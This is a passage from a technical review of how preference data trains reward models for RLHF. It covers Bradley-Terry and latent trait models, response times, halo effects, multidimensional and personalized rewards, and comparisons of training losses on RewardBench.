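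They then trained chatbots on the full dataset. The table's first five rows show how often each model's implicit scores ranked the better response higher.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, according to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
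| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on amounts improved accuracy on important pairs and reduced it on pairs that differed in style, as the theory predicts. But both models were barely better than chance overall, and the results depended heavily on the penalty for moving away from the original model. With a weaker penalty, overall accuracy was 50% for choices and 65% for amounts. With a stronger one, both fell to 34%. In a simulation where a reward model supplied exact gaps, training on the gaps produced a 50% higher average reward than training on choices. Human estimates are much noisier, so training on them would probably produce a smaller gain.

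### When choices are enough

The theorem assumes noiseless labels, but the Bradley-Terry model uses noise in the labels to estimate how much better one response is than another. If the log-odds of each choice equal the difference in value between the two responses, enough choices will reveal these differences in a unit shared by all prompts. People rarely judge the same pair many times, but a reward model can pool data from similar pairs, such as pairs whose responses differ by a spelling mistake.

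This defence depends on knowing how noise relates to value. Zhao and colleagues show that the problem remains if people choose A over B with probability

u_A / (u_A + u_B)

where u is a response's value. This is Bradley and Terry's original formula, with value equal to a response's strength instead of the logarithm of its strength. Choices then reveal only ratios. A response worth 2 beats one worth 1 two-thirds of the time, and a response worth 200 beats one worth 100 just as often, though the second improvement is 100 times as large. The choices themselves can't show whether value is the strength or its logarithm, because both versions predict the same win rates.

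*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) points out that noisy choices don't even reveal which option is better on average without assumptions about the noise. The same problem can arise when choices are pooled across raters. Suppose 30% of raters notice that a response corrects a medical error and value the correction at 10, while the other 70% find the response slightly harder to read and value the change at −1. The average value is 2.3, but the corrected response wins only 30% of comparisons, so Bradley-Terry scores it 0.85 logits below the original.

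Developers can avoid most of these difficulties if they only want to pick the best of several responses to a prompt. As Sun and colleagues argue, it is then enough to rank the responses correctly. There is also no trade-off between prompts, because picking the best poem doesn't affect which medical answer the developer can pick. RLHF is different because it changes a single set of weights that the model uses for every prompt.

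Where trade-offs do matter, a few numerical judgements may be enough. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that the loss stays within a constant factor even when the number of these judgements grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Raters could provide this information by flagging especially bad responses or saying how strong some of their preferences are.

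### Whether latent trait scores do better

A rating scale can distinguish the typo from the medical error if its range is wide enough. The typo might lower a rating from 7 to 6, while the medical error lowers it to 1. But 1 is the lowest possible rating, and annotators already gave it to the answer that named the wrong footballer, so they can't rate advice that could kill someone any lower.

In a latent trait model fitted to these ratings, the gap in logits between two outputs shows how reliably raters put one in a higher category than the other, not how important the difference is. If a project hires more careful raters, the same outputs will be further apart in logits, although the consequences of each error haven't changed.

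The shape of the scale is also a convention. *The Bit Scale* (Wallmark and Wiberg, 2025) explains that analysts can apply any transformation that preserves the order of the scores without changing the model's predictions, as long as they adjust the response curves to match. For example, replacing each quality θ and difficulty δ in a Rasch model with e^θ and e^δ leaves every probability unchanged, but a step from 0 to 1 logit becomes a step of 1.7 units, and a step from 3 to 4 logits becomes a step of 34.5. The paper proposes a scale with a fixed unit, the bit, based on how uncertain the answers to a test are at each trait level. This makes scores easier to compare across populations, but the scale measures information rather than how important a difference in quality is.

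The choice of scale can change which of two systems has the higher average. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) shows that this can happen when researchers compare two groups' happiness using ordered answers such as "pretty happy" and "very happy". Suppose one chatbot's responses have an average latent quality of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while another's have an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If both distributions are normal, exponentiating the scores changes the averages to 3.1 and 6.9, which gives the second chatbot the higher average. Both scales fit the ratings equally well. Some such transformations are implausible, but a developer can't learn from ratings alone how much worse a terrible answer is than a mediocre one.

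A rating form could instead include a question about how much harm an error might cause. A latent trait model could then combine the answers and correct for severe raters, but the information about importance would come from the question, not the model.

### Response times and agreement

Another approach is to look for signs of strength that raters give without being asked. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a model from psychology in which evidence builds up randomly until it reaches a barrier on one side or the other. If u is the difference in value and a is the distance to each barrier, then

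P(better response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2au))

mean decision time = (a/u) · tanh(au)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The first equation is the Bradley-Terry model with a different unit. The table gives the predictions when a is 1.

| Difference in value | Chance of choosing the better response | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

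Doubling the difference from 2 to 4 hardly affects the choices but roughly halves the decision time. So response times add the most information when choices are nearly unanimous, because those choices reveal little about strength of preference.

Good evidence supports this pattern in simple decisions. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, found that response times could rank people by their preferences about money even on questions where they all made the same choice. The pattern also appears in ratings. Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, surveyed about 8,000 people and asked follow-up questions to separate those who had given the same answer. In 25 of 28 comparisons, people with more extreme views had answered the original question significantly faster.

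Response times are harder to interpret when raters compare two long chatbot responses, because they also depend on the length of the text and the rater's reading speed. A short response time may also mean only that the difference is easy to see. Raters can spot a typo at once but may need several minutes to find an error in medical advice, so response times could make the typo seem more important.

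Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use such signals without assuming an exact formula for them. Their method sorts comparisons from the same annotator by response time, for example, and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster choices. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, but ranks comparisons instead of responses. An imaginary comparison with a gap of 0 always comes last, which pushes the score of each chosen response above that of the rejected one. For two comparisons with gaps g₁ and g₂, where the signal suggests that the first preference is stronger, the probability of the ranking is

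e^(g₁) / [e^(g₁) + e^(g₂) + 1] × e^(g₂) / [e^(g₂) + 1]

This probability is 49% if the gaps are 2 and 1, and 22% if they are 1 and 2, so training favours the first set of scores. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same for both sets. With only one comparison to rank, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

In simulations, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's results with 61–83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tested it on MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair of responses, and evaluated the reward models on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. Using agreement among the four annotators as the signal of preference strength raised the score by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. Using the annotators' own ratings of their preferences as slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Response times worked poorly, perhaps because they included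 the time annotators spent explaining their choices and answering other questions.

The most successful signal, agreement among annotators, is a choice frequency, so its success supports the Bradley-Terry idea that consistent choices indicate stronger preferences. But measuring agreement requires several judgements per pair, and most projects collect only one. The benchmark also tests whether a reward model scores the better response higher, not whether its score gaps match the importance of each improvement. Four annotators could all agree on both the typo and the medical error, and ResponseRank would then have no basis for giving the medical error a larger gap.

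## Quality with several dimensions

Even a good measure of preference strength puts all responses on one scale. But responses vary on several qualities, so one answer may be more accurate and another friendlier. A separate problem is that raters may weigh those qualities differently.

Suppose response P scores 2 for accuracy and 0 for friendliness, while response Q scores 1 and 2. If every rater gives both qualities a weight of 0.5, P has a total score of 1 and Q has 1.5. A single score per response then predicts the raters' choices, although it doesn't explain why Q wins. Now suppose half the raters give accuracy a weight of 1 and friendliness 0.2, while the other half give them 0.5 and 1. The first group prefers P by 0.6 logits and chooses it 65% of the time. The second prefers Q by 1.5 logits and chooses P 18% of the time. Across both groups, P is chosen 41% of the time, which corresponds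 to a 0.35-logit lead for Q and doesn't match either group's preference.

### Several latent traits in ratings

Multi-factor analysis extends the one-factor model by giving each item a loading on every trait. With two traits,

yᵢ = μᵢ + λᵢ₁θ₁ + λᵢ₂θ₂ + εᵢ

Multidimensional IRT does the same for rating categories. For a yes/no item,

ln[P(yes) / P(no)] = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − δ

where a₁ and a₂ show how strongly the item depends on each trait. This model is compensatory, meaning that strength on one trait can make up for weakness on another. Suppose raters decide whether a medical answer is acceptable, with a₁ and a₂ both 1 and δ equal to 0. An answer with an accuracy of −3 and a warmth of 3 then gets a "yes" half the time. Raters who reject dangerous advice however kindly it is written need a noncompensatory model, which multiplies a separate probability for each trait. The same answer then gets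 a "yes" about 5% of the time.

Models with several factors also have a rotation problem, because different sets of loadings can fit the same ratings equally well. The table shows two such sets for a form with three items about correctness and three about friendliness.

| Items | First solution, factor 1 | First solution, factor 2 | Second solution, factor 1 | Second solution, factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
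| Correctness | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Friendliness | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |

Both solutions imply a correlation of 0.64 between items of the same kind and 0 between items of different kinds. In the first, the factors are correctness and friendliness. In the second, they are general quality and a contrast between correctness and friendliness. The analyst can't tell from the ratings which solution is right, so they need a rule for choosing. Under a common rule, varimax, they would choose the first solution because its loadings are either large or close to zero. Other rules let the factors correlate, which suits qualities that tend to occur together.

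*Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) uses varimax to compare 200 human evaluations of feedback for students with 2,000 by language models. The two sets of ratings had similar factors for safety and motivation but differed on several teaching qualities. The items for comments on a student's working process and on self-regulation grouped with other teaching qualities in the human ratings, but loaded below 0.30 on every factor in the models' ratings. This suggests that people and models can measure different mixtures of qualities with the same form, though 200 evaluations is a small sample for a five-factor analysis.

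### A facet or a separate trait

The simplest way to handle several dimensions is to keep one latent quality and give each dimension its own difficulty. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* does this for 1,600 summaries of news articles. Eight people and 17 language models rated each summary's coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The paper fits one many-facet Rasch model to the human ratings and another to the language models' ratings, with dimension as a facet.

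In this model, high marks can be harder to get for consistency than for coherence, but the gap in logits has to be the same for every summary. The model therefore can't describe one summary that is coherent but false and another that is clumsy but true. Suppose the first scores 2 for coherence and −2 for consistency, and the second scores the reverse. If the two dimensions are equally difficult, the model gives both summaries a quality of about 0 and predicts the same ratings for them.

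The alternative replaces the single quality θ with a separate trait for each dimension. The model then estimates four traits for each summary, each from a quarter of the ratings. Estimating how the traits correlate can partly compensate for having fewer ratings per trait, because a summary's fluency ratings then help to estimate its coherence. If the correlations are close to 1, treating dimension as a facet is enough.

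Large residuals (differences between actual and predicted ratings) can show where a single quality score isn't enough to explain the ratings. A summary counted as hard to judge on a dimension if its average absolute residual was above the median for that group of raters. For the language models, 74.7% of summaries were hard to judge on consistency and 34.8% on coherence. For people, the figures were 50.8% and 57.3%. The rank correlation between the two groups was 0.37 for estimated summary quality but only 0.09 for difficulty on individual dimensions.

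These figures don't show that consistency is a separate trait, because an average of absolute residuals mixes two kinds of misfit. Suppose the model predicts a 3 from each of four raters. The average absolute residual is 2 if they give 1, 1, 5 and 5, and also 2 if they all give 5. In the first case the raters disagree, while in the second they agree that the summary is better on this dimension than its overall quality implies. Only the second is evidence of a separate trait. Averaging the signed residuals would distinguish the two cases, giving 0 for the first and 2 for the second.

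### One real quality or a halo effect

The summarization ratings that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed look much closer to one-dimensional. Across the 19 systems, the four items had a mean alpha of 0.85. Alpha measures internal consistency and rises with the number of items and their average correlation, so a high value doesn't show that there is only one trait. For four standardized items, 0.85 means an average correlation of about 0.59. The average would be the same if the items formed two pairs, with correlations of 0.90 within each pair and 0.43 between pairs.

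The comparative fit index (CFI) is a better test. It measures how much better the one-factor model fits than a model in which the items are unrelated. The mean CFI was 0.9996, out of a maximum of 1. However, four items have only six correlations, and the model uses four loadings to reproduce them, which leaves only two degrees of freedom for testing its fit. A two-factor model with unrestricted loadings would have seven free parameters even after fixing the rotation, so four items aren't enough to estimate one. RMSEA, another fit measure, is better when lower. Its median was good, at 0.047, but it reached 0.155 for one system.

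Even a perfect fit wouldn't explain why the ratings are correlated. Accurate summaries may also tend to be coherent and complete, or there may be a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression or one striking quality influences the other ratings. A halo effect could have occurred in the summarization project because the same rater scored all four items.

Suppose 60% of the variation in accuracy and coherence ratings comes from a shared source. The table shows the correlation between the two ratings under each explanation, assuming halo effects are independent across raters.

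| Who gives the two ratings | One real quality | A halo in each rater |
|---|---|---|
| The same rater | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Different raters | 0.6 | 0 |

Two people rated 371 of the summaries, so researchers could run this test on the existing data by correlating one person's accuracy ratings with the other's coherence ratings. The test would miss a halo that all raters share, such as when polished prose makes everyone think a summary is more accurate. To detect that, researchers could insert a factual error into a summary without changing its style. If coherence ratings fall as well as accuracy ratings, there is a halo.

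Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found little dependence between items, but that result can't rule out a halo effect when a summary has only one rater. If the rater's good impression of the summary raises all four marks, the model estimates a higher quality for the summary.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows how unstable such checks can be. Twelve language models scored 977 Portuguese essays on five criteria. After a many-facet Rasch model removed the effects of essay quality, severity and difficulty, the average correlation between a model's residuals on different criteria was 0.26, compared with 0.15 for trained people scoring English essays, which suggested that the models had a stronger halo. Sunkavalli then had language models score the English essays on the same criteria as the people, and analysed the models and people together. On two sets of essays, the models' median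 correlations were 0.19 and 0.37, while the four human values ranged from 0.36 to 0.59.

The human values had ranged from about 0 to 0.26 in the first analysis, although the people's ratings were the same in both. The values probably changed because language models outnumbered people in the joint analysis and so dominated the estimates of essay quality. A person who liked an essay more than the models did would then give higher marks than predicted on every criterion. This would look like a halo effect even if the person honestly disagreed with the models about the essay.

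Changing how raters work is more reliable than removing a halo effect afterwards. When Sunkavalli used a separate request for each criterion with six cheaper language models, the median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses separate judgements by default, citing research on halo effects in people that goes back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920.

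Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, tested this with human crowdworkers, who rated restaurant reviews and personal profiles on five criteria. Ratings of the same text varied less across criteria when workers rated all five together than when they rated each separately, as expected from a halo effect. The two formats ran at different times and shared some workers, so the comparison wasn't fully controlled. Separate ratings also cost more, at 2 cents each or 10 cents for all five, compared with 5 cents for rating the five together. Assigning different people to different criteria would be safer still, because one person's impression of a text couldn't then influence several of its ratings.

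### Choices that form a cycle

An overall comparison doesn't show which qualities decided it, and its results may not fit any single score. Consider three responses with these values.

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose a rater picks whichever response is better on more qualities. A beats B on accuracy and warmth, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and warmth. Giving each response a single score can't represent these choices, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% chance for every choice, even though this rater always picks the same response from each pair.

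The cycle comes from counting the qualities on which each response is better. A rater who instead adds up the same qualities with fixed weights can't produce a cycle, because the total is a single score. With equal weights, all three responses here have a total of 6.

Differences between raters can produce a cycle too. Suppose one rater cares only about accuracy, another only about clarity and a third only about warmth, and their rankings are A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, respectively. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Pooled data from three inconsistent raters could look the same. To tell the two cases apart, a project would have to show all three pairs to the same person and record who made each choice.

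A model can represent cycles if it gives each response two coordinates, x and y, and sets the log-odds of A over B to

x_A·y_B − y_A·x_B

Three responses spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 then form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time. But the model no longer provides a score for RLHF to maximise, because how good a response is depends on what it is compared with.

### Pooled raters and the Borda count

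In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, which is information that affected people's choices but that the reward model lacks, such as who the rater was. They prove that when there is hidden context, the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here means the average probability that a response wins against the others.

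Suppose six raters in ten rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other four rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each response wins.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

Response A beats both other responses, but B gets the highest score. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, although B wins only 40%. This happens because fitting the model makes each response's predicted total wins match its observed total. If every pair appears equally often, the response with the most wins therefore gets the highest score.

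This isn't necessarily a mistake, because B may be the better compromise if the first group barely prefers A to B while the second strongly dislikes A. But the result also depends on which responses people compare. Without C, A would score higher than B. If C stayed but nobody compared it with B, A would score 0.41 logits higher than both.

Raters can also gain by giving false answers. If the six who like A best claim to prefer C to B, the averages become 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, and A wins.

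The theorem assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared and that each response can have any score. Neither assumption holds for a typical reward model, which calculates scores from shared features. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also notes that, unlike the candidates in an election, the language model's responses change as data collection continues. The Borda count therefore describes only approximately how RLHF combines preferences.

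Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that comparisons alone, even in unlimited number, are not always enough to rank responses by their average value to raters. Bradley-Terry recovers the right order if hidden context has the same random effect on every response. Regression on ratings recovers the averages more generally, but only if the ratings measure value in a common unit. When people use rating scales differently, those who spread their ratings more widely have more influence on the average.

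Their own method estimates a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response instead of a single score. In one version,

P(A over B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

This is Thurstone's equation with zero correlation. The researchers tested it on a dataset in which people judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The responses explained 89% of the variation in value when the model trained only on helpfulness and 77% when it trained only on harmlessness. They explained 53% when it trained on both, even though the model received no information that the data mixed two instructions.

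The extra information was useful against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. Another version of the new method that scored each response near the bottom of its estimated range preferred the harmful answer for 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. A large σ shows that judgements of a response conflict, but it doesn't identify the qualities involved. In this dataset, a developer could have avoided the problem by recording which instruction each rater followed.

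### Principal components

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, look for several dimensions in ordinary comparisons without knowing who made them. They represent each response by a language model's features and, for each of 550,000 pairs, subtract the rejected response's features from the chosen one's. They then apply principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most. Each direction can act as a separate reward model. For a new user, the method takes a few example choices and gives more weight to the directions that predict them best.

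The researchers tested it on five qualities, including humour and scientific rigour, using five example choices for each. The table shows average accuracy with features from two reward models.

| Method | Gemma 2B features | Llama 3 8B features |
|---|---|---|
| One trained reward direction | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| 100 random directions, uniform | 84.8% | 82.3% |
| 100 random directions, Gaussian | 77.1% | 87.5% |
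| 100 principal components | 90.0% | 93.1% |

The principal components did best, but with the Gemma features, one set of random directions produced 13.4 of the 18.6 points of improvement. Much of the gain therefore came from having many directions and a few examples for choosing among them.

The method also makes little use of people's choices when it finds the directions. Principal component analysis multiplies each difference by itself, so swapping the chosen and rejected responses affects the components only through the average difference, which the researchers subtract first. The components therefore mostly describe how responses vary, not what people like. The method relies more on preferences later, when it uses the examples to set the weights.

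Some components appeared to match particular qualities. One from the Gemma model predicted choices about humour with 96.4% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for the single trained direction. But the researchers found it by testing 100 components on the same items they used to report its accuracy. If 100 independent directions were each no better than chance on 80 items, the best would still be expected to get about 64% right. Selection therefore can't explain the whole result, but it does inflate the reported accuracy.

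### A separate reward for each user

If a project records who made each choice, it can estimate how people weigh different qualities. A low-rank reward model gives each response K scores and gives each user K weights:

P(user u chooses A over B) = logistic(w_u · [R(A) − R(B)])

where R is the list of scores, which all users share, and w_u is the list of user u's weights. This is close to factor analysis, but with choices instead of ratings. Once the model has learned R, a new user needs only K weights, not thousands.

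Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found little benefit from using more than about six scores. Their method estimates a new user's weights from 10 to 20 choices. It picks the pairs for which the user's answer is most uncertain, and 15 pairs chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. Learning R is difficult because it requires several people to judge the same pairs. Most public datasets lack this overlap, so the researchers mainly simulated users with language models.

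They also recruited 28 volunteers, who each made 15 choices to set their weights and 15 to test the result. The volunteers preferred personalized answers to GPT-4o's original ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This shows that the changes were popular, but a stronger test would have included answers personalized for a different volunteer, to check whether the changes suited each person.

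*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) predicts the weights from known characteristics such as age and education. With 20 characteristics and 4,096 response features, a full model needs 81,920 parameters, one for each combination. A model of rank 3 needs 3 × (20 + 4,096), or 12,348. Ignoring constants, the paper's bound on the value lost by choosing worse responses is about 60% lower for the rank-3 model with the same amount of data. The disadvantage is that two people with the same recorded characteristics always get the same weights.

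In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) estimate each user's weights directly from that user's choices, requiring the weights to be positive and add up to 1. They test the method on three datasets. The table shows accuracy for users whose choices weren't in the training data.

| Dataset | Training choices per user | Choices from each new user | Bradley-Terry | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse simulated users | 45 | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
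| Reddit summaries, 40 paid workers | 100 | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| PRISM, 1,286 people | about 4 | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The PRISM result seemed remarkable because the method had so little data from each person. But *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports an error in LoRe's published code. The code stored chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could identify the rejected response from its formatting. In the paper's replication, correcting this reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe started from. LoRe's developers confirmed that the error had affected their reported accuracies, so the table isn't good evidence that the method works.

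Eldagla and colleagues' own method splits each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Unlike LoRe's weights, these weights can be negative, so one user can like what another dislikes even if the model has only one dimension. Setting every δ_u to zero shows how much the personal part contributes.

The test on Community Alignment, a dataset of choices from five countries, included 200 people with a median of 225 pairs each. The original reward model had an accuracy of 64.0%, the corrected LoRe 60.8% and the new method 67.0%. Removing the personal part of the new method changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points. For new users, personalizing from five choices made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the shared weights alone, and 50 choices still brought no improvement. Personalizing had no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

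The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. In one test with 60 simulated users who had opposing tastes, a user's own weights predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for shared weights. When the researchers added artificial preferences to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with only 15 pairs per user.

These results show that disagreement between raters isn't enough to justify personal rewards. Before using them, a developer should check that a user's own weights predict new choices better than the shared weights do. Real users may still want different things. Their weights may depend on the topic, so that someone wants warmth in advice about grief but not in a tax answer. The features also came from a reward model trained on pooled preferences, and that training may have lost information about what divides people.

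### Are the recovered directions constructs?

In psychometrics, a construct has a definition that researchers can test. Kennedy and colleagues, for example, defined levels of hate speech before writing items, then checked whether the items' difficulties followed the expected order. With principal components and low-rank rewards, an algorithm first finds a direction that helps describe the data, and someone names it afterwards.

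Low-rank rewards have the same rotation problem as factor analysis. Rotating the K scores and adjusting the weights to match leaves every prediction unchanged. The data therefore don't justify naming an individual score unless the analyst has a reason for choosing that rotation. Eldagla and colleagues recommend varimax when an analyst needs interpretable dimensions of personal preference. Principal components avoid the ambiguity by requiring perpendicular directions ordered by variance, but real qualities such as accuracy and clarity don't have to be perpendicular.

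A construct should also reappear in a new sample. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 people in half and estimated the shared direction separately in each half. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, where 1 means identical, but the scores they produced had a correlation of 0.92. Since the two halves agreed about which responses were better despite having quite different directions, it would be unsafe to name a quality from the direction alone.

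The names can be unstable because they depend on examples written by a language model. To find a direction for "confidence", for example, the researchers had a model write pairs of responses that differed in confidence. They then compared these concept directions with the shared direction. When a different language model wrote the examples from the same prompts, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions averaged 0.67 across six concepts. For repetition it was −0.25, meaning the two directions were partly opposed.

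Shenfeld and colleagues provide more encouraging evidence. They simulated users with known preferences on seven attributes, and the method recovered dimensions similar to the original attributes, which GPT-4 labelled "informal vs. formal" and "conciseness vs. elaborateness". The method can therefore find simple preferences that researchers have built into the data, but real preferences may not divide into such clear dimensions.

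For now, the recovered directions are better seen as candidate constructs. To test a supposed "warmth" direction, researchers could select new responses that score high or low on it and ask people to rate their warmth, accuracy and length without seeing the scores. If the direction measures warmth, it should predict warmth ratings much better than accuracy or length ratings, and this result should hold with different raters and prompts. Attribute ratings could also help researchers choose a rotation by linking each direction to a quality that raters have judged.

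## Reward models trained on both kinds of data

Developers can also train a reward model directly on ratings. They usually use regression, training the network to predict a response's average rating by reducing the squared error. Regression has no parameters for rater severity, scale use or thresholds, and it treats all steps on the scale as equal in size. The main experiments that compare ratings with comparisons in reward modeling use plain regression for the ratings, so they test feedback formats and their loss functions more than they test latent trait models.

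### Annotators who rated and then chose

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected ratings and choices for the same prompts and responses. Three to five annotators usually judged each prompt's two responses. They rated both on five attributes, including helpfulness from 0 to 4, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

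The researchers coded the choices from −3 ("response 1 is much better") to 3 ("response 2 is much better"). For each pair, they kept the three most similar answers and rounded their average to a whole number. They dropped pairs whose three answers spanned more than two points or whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs, of which they used 6,766 for training.

Weighted kappa, the agreement statistic described earlier, rose from 0.489 for the raw answers to 0.843 after the researchers removed outliers and pairs with widely spread answers, and to 0.878 after they removed the zeros. But keeping the most similar answers raises agreement automatically, so the final kappa measures agreement only among the answers that were kept. Suppose five annotators answer −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The three most similar answers are 1, 2 and 3, so the dataset records the pair as a clear win for response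 2, although two of the five annotators preferred response 1.

The choices mostly followed the ratings. Strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. When the overall label was "much better", the two responses' ratings differed by 3 or 4 points in 93.4% of cases. But the overall label still favoured one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

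### Three losses for graded choices

Wang and colleagues tried three ways of training on the choices. Let g be the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, and let m be the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. The losses are

regular = ln(1 + e^(−g))

margin = ln(1 + e^(−(g − m)))

scaled = m · ln(1 + e^(−g))

The regular loss ignores the strength of the preference. The margin loss, which Meta's Llama 2 team had introduced, requires a larger gap between the two responses' rewards when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the data.

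| Predicted gap | Annotators' label | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Much better | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | Much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −3 | Slightly better | 3.05 | 4.02 | 3.05 |
| −3 | Much better | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss stays high when the model scores the preferred response above the other by too little, while the scaled loss is largest when the model scores the rejected response far above one that annotators strongly preferred.

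The losses also differ in what they imply about the size of an improvement. In the earlier example of a typo and a medical error, 99 out of 100 raters choose the corrected response in each pair. Suppose every rater, including the one who picks the wrong response, calls the difference slight for the typo and large for the medical error. The regular and scaled losses are both lowest at a gap of 4.6 logits for either pair, because multiplying a loss by 3 doesn't move its minimum. The margin loss is lowest at 5.6 logits for the typo and 7.6 for the medical error.

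The scaled loss therefore gives strong preferences more weight in training, but it doesn't by itself produce larger score gaps for them. A developer who wants the scores to reflect how much an improvement matters would have more reason to use the margin loss, or to train on stated amounts as Whitfill and Slocum did.

### The scores on RewardBench

Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model has to give the better of two responses a higher score. They trained every model in the table from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

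| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then regular Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then margin Bradley-Terry | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
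| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

The extrapolation in the last row pushes the network's weights further in the direction that the second stage of training had already moved them.

The researchers conclude that the format and the training method don't matter much, as long as the loss uses all the information in the annotations. The small gap of 0.3 points between helpfulness regression and scaled Bradley-Terry fits this conclusion. But the researchers tried three learning rates for each method, tested up to four saved versions of each model, and reported the version with the highest RewardBench score. Even without this selection, an accuracy of 93% on 2,985 tasks would have a standard error of about half a point. A 0.3-point gap is therefore too small to rank regression against scaled Bradley-Terry, and the 1.5-point gap between regression and regular Bradley-Terry is only moderate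 evidence.

The benefit of combining the formats has better support because the researchers ran a control. Starting from the helpfulness regression model, they trained with the scaled loss on the annotators' choices in one run and on pairs made from the ratings in another. Training on the choices raised the score from 93.0 to 93.7, while training on the converted ratings gave 92.9. The starting model and the loss were the same in both runs, so the choices seem to have added information that the ratings lacked.

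Reversing the order didn't work. A model trained first on choices and then on ratings scored 92.2. The researchers attribute this to the Bradley-Terry scores, which had spread from about −35 to 5, so the network started training on the 0-to-4 ratings with huge errors.

Dropping disagreements also helped. The score fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when the researchers kept the pairs with widely spread answers, and to 92.3 when they also used every annotation instead of the three most similar. Filtering can therefore improve a reward model even though it inflates the agreement statistic. A rater model is another way to handle these disagreements, but the study didn't try one.

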